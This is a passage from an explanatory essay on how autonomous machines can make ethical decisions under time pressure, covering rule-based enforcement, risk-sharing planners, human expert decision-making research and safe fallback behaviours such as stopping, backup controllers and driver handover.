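Seven planning and robotics experts tried two ways of making the car meet a set of moral requirements. When they changed the rewards directly, most of their policies broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. With the separate constraint, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as possible, and the work took 24 minutes on average instead of 45. The sample is small, but the result supports keeping the moral constraint separate from the rewards.

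Early planning can also reveal that no policy satisfies the principle. Designers would much rather learn this before the car is on the road.

### Weighing several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by Kolker and colleagues, describes a planner that also works offline, meaning before the machine acts, but does not require designers to settle on one ethical theory. After finding the undominated plans, the planner chooses between them by "hypothetical retrospection", a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

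An outcome is an objection to a plan if, under some ethical theory, it is worse than an outcome of another plan and the other plan was already the better choice when the decision was made. A plan is therefore not penalised for bad luck alone. The planner weights each objection by the probability of the outcome, adds them up for each plan, and picks the plan with the lowest total, which is called the plan's non-acceptability.

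In the case of Hal and Carla's insulin, when the two people's interests ranked equally, the planner chose theft, which had a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank raised the figure to 0.237 but did not change the choice. When Carla's interests took priority, the planner had Hal wait at home, because any risk to her was unacceptable.

Each run took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, so a machine could solve a problem this small during an emergency. But Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory use to grow exponentially as problems get larger, and they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Doing the analysis in advance allows for longer runs, but only up to a point. If each added fact doubled the run time, a 0.07-second run would take about 20 hours with 20 more facts and over two years with 30 more.

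### Rules with a trigger, a deadline and exceptions

Many designers would find it easier to write rules than to build a complete model. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues published a method for turning broad principles into rules that reflect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Each rule has a trigger, a response and any number of "unless" clauses. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that opens the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it explains why it won't. Under a second exception, the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

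De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. One of them applies at mealtimes:

- **If** the patient is not ready, remind the patient to eat.
- **Unless** the patient is asleep: gently wake the patient within 5 minutes, or else alert a nurse.
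- **Unless** the patient is in REM sleep, a stage associated with vivid dreams: do not wake the patient, and inform a nurse.
- **Unless** the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar): alert a nurse.

Each exception applies only if all the conditions above it also hold, so the last line affects only patients in REM sleep. If a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia is awake, the robot only gives a reminder, and if the patient is in a lighter stage of sleep, it tries to wake them. This may be sensible, since eating raises blood sugar, but a nurse who read the last line as covering every patient at risk would be mistaken. The designers have plenty of time to notice such a gap before the robot is used with patients.

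### Finding conflicts before deployment

Rules that are reasonable on their own can conflict. Suppose a delivery drone must sound its siren within one second of losing power and keep the siren off over hospitals. It can obey both rules until it loses power over a hospital, and then it has to break one.

Software can search for conflicts between rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates SLEEC rules into classical logic, so that a program can check whether they are consistent and work out which obligations follow from the facts. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) distinguishes vacuous conflicts, in which triggering a rule always leads to a violation, from situational conflicts, in which it does so only in some circumstances. To find a situational conflict, a program searches for a sequence of events in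 which the system has broken no rule so far but cannot avoid breaking one later.

The tool in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) checks for both kinds of conflict and for redundant rules. It also detects rule sets that are too strict for the system to do its job, and rule sets that allow something its designers wanted to prevent.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) used this tool on a system that monitors patients' vital signs. The tool found a conflict that arises if a patient's new consent settings take effect while the system is tracking the patient outdoors. The new settings forbid the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring them, so the controller gets stuck. Here a fact changes during a task, and the designers found the problem without putting a patient at risk.

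The tool identifies the conflict, but people still have to resolve it. The drone's designers could add "unless the drone has lost power" to the hospital rule, which would put the warning ahead of the patients' rest, or they could give the patients' rest priority. They have days to decide and to run a check that might be far too slow for a drone in flight.

### Enforcing the rules on a robot

De Sanctis and colleagues also built a system, SLEEC@run.time, that applies the stored rules while the robot works. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is asleep". An enforcer evaluates the rules to determine what the robot must do. An executor translates this into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

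The system produced the expected instruction in all 750 test cases, which used random combinations of conditions. The robot received the instruction an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. In 76 milliseconds, the falling drone would drop 38 centimetres. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of the delay, and processing and communication took most of the rest.

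The researchers also tested artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The robot's nine rules have only 23 clauses. The largest rule set they found in earlier work has 39 rules for a car, and evaluating a set of about that size took about 15 milliseconds.

These are good results for speed, but they cover only part of the task. The test program supplied the conditions, so the robot did not have to recognise a sleeping patient. The timing stopped when the robot received its instruction, but a robot must reach a stable state before it can safely change tasks. The researchers demonstrated one of the rules on a humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet handle time limits such as the 5 minutes in the mealtime rule.

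The 750 correct answers also only show that the system follows its rules. To find out whether the rules were good, the researchers interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC. The interviews led to several changes. For example, if a patient wants the door shut for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot now asks before acting. Nurses and patients might well have suggested other changes.

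### Preferences that change after deployment

Even good rules can stop suiting the people they affect. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that ethical preferences differ between people, depend on context and change over time, so designers cannot settle them permanently. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. The acceptable disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season, and the people living nearby may change their minds about privacy.

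Autili and colleagues borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers legal and safety requirements, such as airspace rules, which a drone must always obey. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain within those limits. Autili and colleagues want systems to collect and revise people's preferences about these choices during operation, and to negotiate when those preferences conflict. Designers would specify how the system does this, but not the preferences themselves. The proposal is a research agenda, and they have not tested a system built this way.

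Negotiation takes time, so a drone that negotiated during an emergency would again be short of time. But the preferences in this example change over weeks or seasons, so the drone could update them between flights. SLEEC@run.time lets people upload new rules while the robot is running. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats rules as guardrails that people can revise, extend or temporarily override.

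Every change to the constraints can create new conflicts, so somebody has to run the checks again. If constraints are easy to change, a hurried operator or an intruder can also switch off a protection more easily. Arkin's two-key permission guards against this for the most important constraints, but makes them slower to correct.

### Sharing risk on the road

Traffic varies too much for a car to store an action for every arrangement of vehicles and people. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore fix only the ethical principles in advance and have the car calculate the risks as it drives. At each time step, the program generates many possible paths. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate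 depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and leaves out people's age and gender by design.

The program rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless no others are available. It then scores the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress. The risk score combines the average risk, the inequality between people's risks, the worst possible harm, and a reduction for the risks of people responsible for the danger.

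Suppose a car has two paths past a cyclist. If only average risk and inequality matter, the scores are as follows.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average risk | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Difference between the two risks | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.070 | 0.045 |
| Score if inequality has one tenth of the weight | 0.034 | 0.036 |

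The car takes the path with the lowest score. With equal weights it takes path B, which is fairer but has a higher average risk, and with the lower weight for inequality it takes path A. The calculation is quick either way, but somebody has to choose the weight beforehand. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests and left the final values to public agreement.

They compared their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. The highest risks to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people were significantly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. However, the harm to vulnerable people in the simulated accidents was about the same with both planners, though this comparison is weak because there were few accidents. The other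 road users did not react to the car, and the tests left out the principle about responsibility.

A stored principle can also rest on a questionable assumption. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, note that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver who has the car in a blind spot faces more uncertainty than the car does. Their own planner takes account of each road user's perspective. In 683 simulated scenarios, it increased the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent, compared with a planner that considered only the car's risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because good models of it do not yet exist.

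### Cases nobody foresaw

Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, raises the main objection to all these methods. The world is "open", meaning that a robot will meet objects and events its designers never imagined. Scheutz accepts that designers may be able to compute decisions in advance for limited domains, but not for an open world.

He also doubts that designers can solve the problem by amending the rules. Suppose they forbid a harmful action. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be harmful, so they forbid inaction too. In some situations every option is now forbidden, and the robot needs a way to choose among them. If it picks the action that best serves its task, that action may not do the least harm.

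One of his examples shows how a stored rule depends on facts its designers took for granted. A care robot must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any medication. Its patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller that would be safe, but the wireless connection is down. The rule is sensible when somebody can answer the call, but here it leaves the patient in pain for no benefit. The designers could have added "unless the supervisor is unreachable", but only if they had thought of it.

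A similar problem affects the planners. Svegliato and colleagues warn that their system is only as good as its model, and give the example of a car whose model includes pedestrians but not wildlife. That car represents a road full of deer and an empty road as the same state, so it looks up the same action for both. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner may count a pedestrian who runs into traffic as partly responsible for the danger. They acknowledge that the car cannot tell whether the pedestrian is careless or running for their life.

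Defenders of advance analysis can reply that new cases may partly resemble earlier ones. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) presents a driving program trained in advance with penalties for putting people at risk. In 75 real-world scenarios not used in training, it produced less overall risk than versions trained without those penalties. This is evidence that a stored policy can handle unfamiliar arrangements of traffic, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of event, such as a parade or a flood.

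Designers can also add exceptions as they discover them, and SLEEC rules make this easy. If one robot in a fleet of a thousand meets the case of the missing supervisor, the other 999 can have the new clause the next day, but this doesn't help the first patient. De Sanctis and colleagues also did not measure what happens when somebody changes the rules during a task.

### Can a machine recognise an unfamiliar case?

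To protect the first patient, the robot would have to detect that its rules do not fit the situation. Designers can enable it to do so when the rules depend on assumptions they are aware of. They could store the assumption "the supervisor can answer" with the medication rule, much as a truth maintenance system links a conclusion to its reasons, and have the robot check the assumption before applying the rule.

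Assumptions that nobody noticed are harder to handle. SLEEC@run.time treats a situation as ethically acceptable when it triggers no rule, because it assumes the rules are complete. It therefore responds the same way to a harmless situation and to one its designers overlooked. *LEGOS-SLEEC*'s check for loose rules helps only if somebody has already described the behaviour to prevent. The published tests of the governor, the two offline planners and SLEEC@run.time did not measure how well any of them recognises a case outside its rules or model.

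Even a good detector would help only if the machine had a better action to fall back on. Suppose the stored rules give the right answer in 95 of every 100 emergencies and the wrong one in the other 5. A detector catches 4 of those 5 but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the 95. The machine now applies a wrong rule only once, but it sets its rules aside in 13.5 emergencies out of 100, including 9.5 that the rules would have handled correctly. The detector reduces bad outcomes overall only if the fallback action works in more than about 70 per cent of the cases where it is used.

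## How do people decide well at speed, and can machines do the same?

Fire commanders and emergency doctors regularly face cases that no rulebook covers, with no time for a full analysis, and many of them still act well. A machine that could decide as they do would have another way to choose an action when its stored rules did not fit. Whether a machine can do this depends on what makes these people good at deciding quickly.

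### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through it on a timeline, asking at each point why the officer had acted that way and what else the officer could have done. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, and at 39 of these someone's life was in danger.

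Officers compared options at only 18 of the 156 decision points, or just under 12 per cent, although the researchers had expected them to narrow their choice to two options and compare those. At 127 points they recognised the situation as a typical one and did what such situations usually call for, and at the other 11 they had to devise a new course of action. They made nearly four fifths of the decisions in less than a minute. Many officers did not feel that they had decided anything, and the interviewers often had to suggest the alternatives themselves.

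Klein later described this strategy, called recognition-primed decision, with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The commander recognises a familiar pattern, which brings one plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out in this building. The commander takes the action if it would work, modifies it if it has a flaw, and turns to the next most plausible action only if modifying it is difficult. Unlike a step-wise procedure, this strategy gives the commander a candidate action almost from the start.

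Recognition can also alert an officer that something is wrong. One firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers inferred that he had noticed a mismatch with the usual pattern of heat, sound and water.

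Officers deliberated more when they lacked experience. A fire at an oil pumping station took almost a week to contain, and nobody on the local crews had fought anything like it. Officers there compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, but at 10 of 134 in all the other incidents combined. They also had more time and worked in groups, so inexperience may not be the only reason.

The officers described their thinking from memory, which is an imperfect record of it. To avoid prompting the answers they got, the interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for other explanations only when that failed. They did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. They also did not grade the decisions, some of which were mistakes, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether comparing more options would have led to better decisions.

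### A quick method for emergency medicine

Commanders were mostly choosing how to fight a fire. Kenneth Iserson, a professor of emergency medicine, designed a method specifically for ethical dilemmas. *Preparing for the Unexpected* (Edwards and Robey, 2010) summarises it in three steps.

1. If a law, policy or precedent fits the case closely enough, follow it.
2. If none does, look for an option that buys time without adding to the patient's risk, and use the time to gather information or consult someone.
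3. If the decision cannot wait, use a practised way of reasoning, with three tests.
   - **Impartiality:** would you want this done if you were the patient?
   - **Universality:** would you do the same in all similar cases?
   - **Justifiability:** could you defend the decision to other people?

EMRA's *The Ethics Dilemma* traces the tests to the philosophers John Stuart Mill, Immanuel Kant and David Gauthier.

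Suppose an unconscious patient is struggling to breathe, and a friend says the patient would refuse a ventilator. If the hospital's policy is to rely only on written refusals, the doctor follows it. If there is no policy, the doctor might support the patient's breathing with a mask for a few minutes while someone calls the family. The doctor applies the three tests only if the mask is not enough and nobody answers.

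Unlike Maner's twelve-stage procedure, this method can end after the first step. The second step, unusually, changes the deadline. If the falling drone had a parachute that halved its speed to 2.5 metres per second, it would have 16 seconds instead of 8. But if the drone could not steer under the parachute, it might drift into traffic, and Iserson's condition about added risk would then rule the parachute out.

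The third step is harder to program than it looks because it requires knowledge that doctors draw from experience. The impartiality test is a form of the golden rule, so the machine has to know what this patient would want. For the universality test, it has to know which cases are similar.

They also prepare. Iserson (2006), in *Ethical Principles*, writes that emergency clinicians need action plans ready before a dilemma arises. In Relias Media's *Real-time consults meet needs of ED doctors, but rarely exist*, he recommends that ethicists help them write policies for recurring problems, such as resuscitation attempts that neither the patient nor the family wants. Each new policy lets clinicians settle some cases at the first step instead of the third.

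Edwards and Robey consider the method most useful for experienced clinicians. Many trainees go straight to the third step because they do not know the precedents or the medical techniques for gaining time. Edwards and Robey therefore have trainees first ask what kind of ethical problem they face, since nobody can look up a rule without knowing that. Edwards and Robey report no trial testing whether either method improves decisions.

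### Does time pressure change moral judgement?

Psychologists have tested quick moral judgement mostly on people with no special experience. Many of their experiments are based on Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional response tends to produce deontological judgements, such as "it is wrong to kill him", while slower, controlled reasoning tends to produce consequentialist ones, such as "killing him would save five". If the theory is right, people in a hurry will give more deontological answers.

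Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this on 67 psychology students. They read ten dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit several others, and judged whether the harmful act was right. One group had to answer within 8 seconds, and the other had to think for 3 minutes first. The table gives the share of "no" answers, which the researchers classed as deontological.

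| Type of dilemma | Within 8 seconds | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct physical harm, used as a means to save others | 52% | 31% |
| Direct physical harm, as a side effect of saving others | 21% | 26% |
| Less direct harm | 42% | 35% |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. It is based on three dilemmas, including whether to throw a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. In a second experiment, 80 students had no time limit but were told either to answer quickly or to deliberate, and the figures were similar, at 50 and 32 per cent.

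Another group spent the 3 minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. Only 31 per cent of their answers to the same three dilemmas were "no", the same share as in the group that had spent the time thinking. If that result is reliable, the delay mattered more than conscious reasoning.

Later studies often failed to find the effect. Tinghög and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested about 1,100 people. Those under time pressure gave consequentialist answers 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent for those who had to wait. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites studies in which time pressure made consequentialist answers rarer, made them more common or had no effect. It also cites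 one in which the effect depended on whether killing one person would save five or 500.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies restricted people's time, while others tired them, distracted them or told them how to think. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts, and was not quite statistically significant. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the more reflective group would give more consequentialist answers than one from the other group about 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. There were also signs that small studies with contrary results had gone unpublished, and one standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02.

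Even a large effect would not show that speed makes moral judgement worse. Someone who believes it is always wrong to throw a passenger overboard would say the hurried students did better. Hurried answers may also differ for reasons unrelated to moral reasoning. *Rushing to Appear Virtuous* (Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler, 2019) reports that time pressure increases "socially desirable responding", the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

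Speed looked harmful in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), an experiment based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with the other or betray them. Under time pressure, players made less use of punishment that promotes cooperation and were more likely to punish regardless of what had happened in the game.

None of these experiments recreates what a fire commander does. The students in Suter and Hertwig's experiment had about 27 seconds to read each dilemma before the 8 seconds began, and the text gave them all the facts. A commander has to work out the facts from smoke, heat and noise, and much of the skill is in doing that.

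### Fast rules with slower correction

In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) proposes a robot that would respond to moral problems at three speeds. The fastest responses would come from rules that fire when a situation matches a pattern. Kuipers takes the patterns from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that quick moral reactions have six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For example, if the robot saw a man clubbing a seal, the scene would match the pattern for harm, the opposite of care.

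The second part reasons more slowly, mainly to explain and justify what the first did. In the slowest part, which is social, people's examples and arguments gradually change the robot's rules, and the robot's example may influence people in turn. In a companion paper, *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016), Kuipers writes that a quick judgement has to be "pre-compiled" into rules, while moral deliberation across a society can continue for centuries, as it did over slavery.

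The second part works differently from the slow model in AgileThinker, whose half-finished plans guide the fast model's next move. Kuipers follows Haidt, who thinks people's reasoning rarely changes their own immediate judgement. That may be true of people, but copying it in a machine is questionable. If a drone chose the roof because of one rule and then gave a different, better-sounding justification, investigators would not learn why it had landed there. An engineer could avoid this by logging which rule fired and basing the explanation on the log.

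Kuipers also argues that ethical behaviour has to start long before a crisis. If a child steps out too close for a self-driving car to stop, and swerving would endanger the passengers, he thinks there is no right answer. The car should already have slowed down in a narrow street with a blocked view. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, and about 9 metres from 30. If the child appears 12 metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time. Driving slowly also signals to other people that the car is taking care.

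This is only a design outline. In 2016, Kuipers thought computer vision could not yet recognise the moral content of a scene, but he expected substantial progress within a decade.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen give reflection after acting a larger role in their book *Moral Machines*. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the book, Allen says that no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action, so moral agents need dispositions to react acceptably. They can ask a few questions before acting and must return to the rest afterwards, hoping to adjust their response for the next similar case. People can make some of these adjustments through regret or shame, or through a reasoned decision to live up to a principle.

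A machine's rushed decisions could also be reviewed afterwards, without any need for regret. After a drone's emergency landing, a computer on the ground could spend a night on the analysis that the drone had no time for. If the drone had landed on the roof and the full analysis favoured the car park, engineers could find and correct the rule responsible. However, the review would rely on the facts recorded in the flight log, so it would not reveal if those facts were out of date.

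### Choosing how much to think

Kuipers and Allen both want a quick response first and reflection later. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, would have a machine choose how much reasoning to do in each case. They start from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out what everyone would agree to usually takes too much time and effort, so the machine would approximate the answer.

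The approximations differ in how the machine reaches an agreement and in what the agreement covers. The machine can simulate a negotiation, reuse an earlier result, or have people negotiate. The agreement can cover one case, the weight to give each person's welfare, or a general rule.

| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | The machine simulates | The machine reuses a result |
|---|---|---|---|
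| One case | Direct talks | A virtual bargain between models of the people affected | A precedent |
| Weights for people's welfare | A health body divides scarce resources | An estimate of how much weight each person would infer that an action gives them | Stored weights |
| A general rule | A legislature | A test of what would happen if everyone followed the rule | A stored rule |

Direct talks come closest to the ideal, and stored rules need the least computation. To choose between methods, Levine and colleagues suggest maximising

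E[(Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*]

Here Δ*u*₁ is the first person's gain compared with having no agreement, and so on for all *n* people. *C* is the cost of using the method. E is the expected value, which is needed because the machine is uncertain about what people want.

Suppose a decision affects two people. A stored rule would give them gains of 2 and 3, for a product of 6. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 for using the rule leaves a score of 5.5. A simulated bargain would find a solution with gains of 3 and 4, for a product of 12. Subtracting its penalty of 4 leaves 8, so the bargain is better. If delay in an emergency raised the bargain's penalty to 8, its score would fall to 4 and the rule would be better.

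However, this formula's choice can depend on the units used. If an engineer expressed the same gains and costs in units half as large, every number would double. The rule would score 4 × 6 − 1 = 23 and the bargain 6 × 8 − 16 = 32, so the machine would now bargain in the emergency, although the situation had not changed. Using the geometric mean of the gains instead of their product would prevent this. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one possible version, and their experiment did not use it.

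In the experiment, researchers gave language models 240 cases that an AI agent might encounter, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague could not be reached. Following the usual rule was best for everyone in the 120 easy cases, while everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule in the 120 hard ones. The researchers told the models to follow rules, simulate a bargain, or choose between these methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. They also tested a prompt that contained only a request for a decision.

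Rule-following used few tokens and was accurate on easy cases but often wrong on hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but used the most tokens. Models that chose their own method fell in between, usually applying rules to easy cases and bargaining more often on hard ones. The benefit was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

"Right" here means matching answers the researchers had derived from contractualism, which gave bargaining an advantage. The models also had no deadline, which matters because emergencies tend to be both unusual and serious, and the experiment's instructions call for the slower method in such cases. A drone that followed those instructions in an emergency 40 metres above a town would start simulating a negotiation. To avoid this, it would need to check how much time it had before considering how unusual or serious the case was.

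Whether or not time is short, this approach gives a machine a basis for making exceptions, because the machine stores a rule together with the agreement it stands for. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban protects nobody.

### Can a machine acquire expert intuition?

Stored patterns are only as reliable as the experience behind them. Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, who studied its successes, agreed that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learners need immediate and accurate feedback. Feeling confident is no substitute for these conditions. As a young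 man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how well they would do, but their results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

Fire commanders get feedback that quickly shows whether a decision is working. One officer in Klein's study sprayed water on a fire and looked for the white smoke that appears when a fire is going out. When none had appeared after about 30 seconds, he began to doubt that he had found the source of the fire.

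Moral emergencies provide much less feedback on whether a decision was good. If a drone lands on a roof and nobody is hurt, it may have chosen well or been lucky. Landing at a site with a 5 per cent chance of injury will hurt nobody 19 times out of 20, on average. People may also disagree about whether the choice was right even when they know what happened.

Suppose a fleet has ten such emergencies a year, and its engineers want to know which of two landing rules is safer. One leads to an injury in 5 per cent of emergencies and the other in 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, the engineers would need about 430 emergencies under each rule, or 860 in total, which would take about 86 years.

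A fire commander needs decades to see enough fires. Machines can practise much faster in simulators, and every machine in a fleet can share what one has learned. But a simulator gives accurate feedback only about things its designers have modelled correctly.

Designers could instead train a machine to imitate quick judgements by experienced people. A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, described by Kahneman and Klein, gives this idea some support. Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because people judge the same case differently on different days and a model does not. However, such a model also reproduces any mistake the clinician makes consistently.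 Goldberg could detect these mistakes because he had independent diagnoses for 861 patients, but no comparable list of correct answers exists for moral emergencies.

### Should machines decide as people do?

*Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short 2023 workshop paper, argues that the right way for an agent to make moral decisions depends on its capacities. Some machines should therefore use different procedures from people, even if both are trying to do the same thing.

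Fire commanders consider one option at a time because people recognise patterns quickly and compare long lists slowly. Machines may compare long lists quickly and recognise patterns slowly. The first Bristol robot tested about 30 actions every half second, which no commander could do. Suppose a drone has already estimated the chance of injury at three landing sites as 8, 5 and 2 per cent, and treats anything under 10 per cent as acceptable. If it took the first acceptable site, as a commander would, it might choose the one with an 8 per cent risk. Comparing all three would take a tiny fraction of a second and reduce the risk to 2 per cent.

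The commanders' strategy makes more sense when each evaluation is slow. If the drone needed 3 seconds to simulate a landing at one site and 3 more to fly there, it could test only one site in its 8 seconds. Its first choice of site would then matter a great deal, and a good stored pattern could guide that choice.

The argument from capacities has a limit, because people who share streets and hospitals with machines have to predict what the machines will do. A cyclist at a junction guesses what a car will do from how human drivers behave. If a driverless car calculated that a sudden swerve was slightly safer for everyone, but no human driver would have swerved, the cyclist might ride into its path. The car should therefore account for the cyclist's likely reaction, and sometimes the safest choice will be the one a careful human driver would have made.

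## What should a machine do when time runs out?

A procedure that runs out of time still has a result, because the machine keeps moving while it reasons. In the school bus example from *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the bus has less than a second to choose between continuing straight over a 400-metre bluff, stopping by hitting a lone cyclist at 30 kilometres per hour, and stopping by colliding head-on with a car full of elderly people at the equivalent of 65. If the algorithm is still comparing the cyclist with the people in the car when the second ends, the bus and its twenty children go over the bluff by default, because the bus was already heading that way.

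The designers could have added a crude rule that if the bus has made no decision after half a second, it takes the stop with the lowest impact speed. The bus would then hit the cyclist. Someone who thinks it wrong to steer into a bystander may reject this rule, but should then defend the bluff openly rather than let the outcome depend on how long a calculation takes.

A safe default is the action a system takes if deliberation ends before it has a better answer ready. It differs from a stopping rule, which determines when deliberation ends. The default is meant to be safe, but it can still cause harm, such as hitting a cyclist. Engineers mostly use three defaults: coming to a stop, switching to a simpler program, or handing over to a person. The evidence on all three comes mainly from automated vehicles that do not reason explicitly about ethics, but a vehicle that did would need the same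 defaults.

### Coming to a stop

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the usual goal a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive to a parking space.

Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" under J3016 need not minimize risk in any objective sense, and that safety is outside the standard's stated scope. A car that stops on a railway crossing can meet the definition because it is stable and stopped, even though a train could hit it.

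This default also requires that the machine be able to wait. A car on a quiet street can wait, and a hovering drone can until its battery runs out, but the falling drone cannot.

### Switching to a simpler program

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, while a simple one, whose behaviour engineers have verified, stands by. The engineers work out beforehand the states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the machine outside those states.

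An ethical reasoner has to finish while the backup controller can still prevent a collision, which is well before the collision itself. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) and its backup controller can only brake. At 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.4 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup when the obstacle is 15.2 metres away. If the obstacle came into view at 30 metres, the reasoner has about 1.1 seconds to find something better than braking. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the reasoner has 0.3 seconds.

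Engineers who build a system this way can leave the ethical reasoner unverified, because the safety argument relies on the monitor and the backup. That is a great advantage if the reasoner is a neural network nobody fully understands. But the verification covers only what the engineers put into their model. They can prove that a car will stop before it reaches an obstacle without checking whether the stopped car will block an ambulance. A controller verified to avoid collisions also doesn't help in the case of the school bus, where every available path ends in a crash.

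### Handing over to a person

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply but the United States does not, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways by themselves while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin at once.

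Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to resume control. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under 3 seconds on average. But when Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people take over in a simulator with no emergency in progress, their times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26.

A driver can also have control of the car without understanding the situation. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers given 7, but generally drove worse.

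During a 10-second handover, a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 361 metres, and the system has to drive competently all the way. A handover therefore suits problems that the system can detect well in advance, such as the end of a motorway. The falling drone would hit the ground in 8 seconds, before a handover of that length was over, and in the Tempe collision the operator took the wheel a fiftieth of a second before impact.

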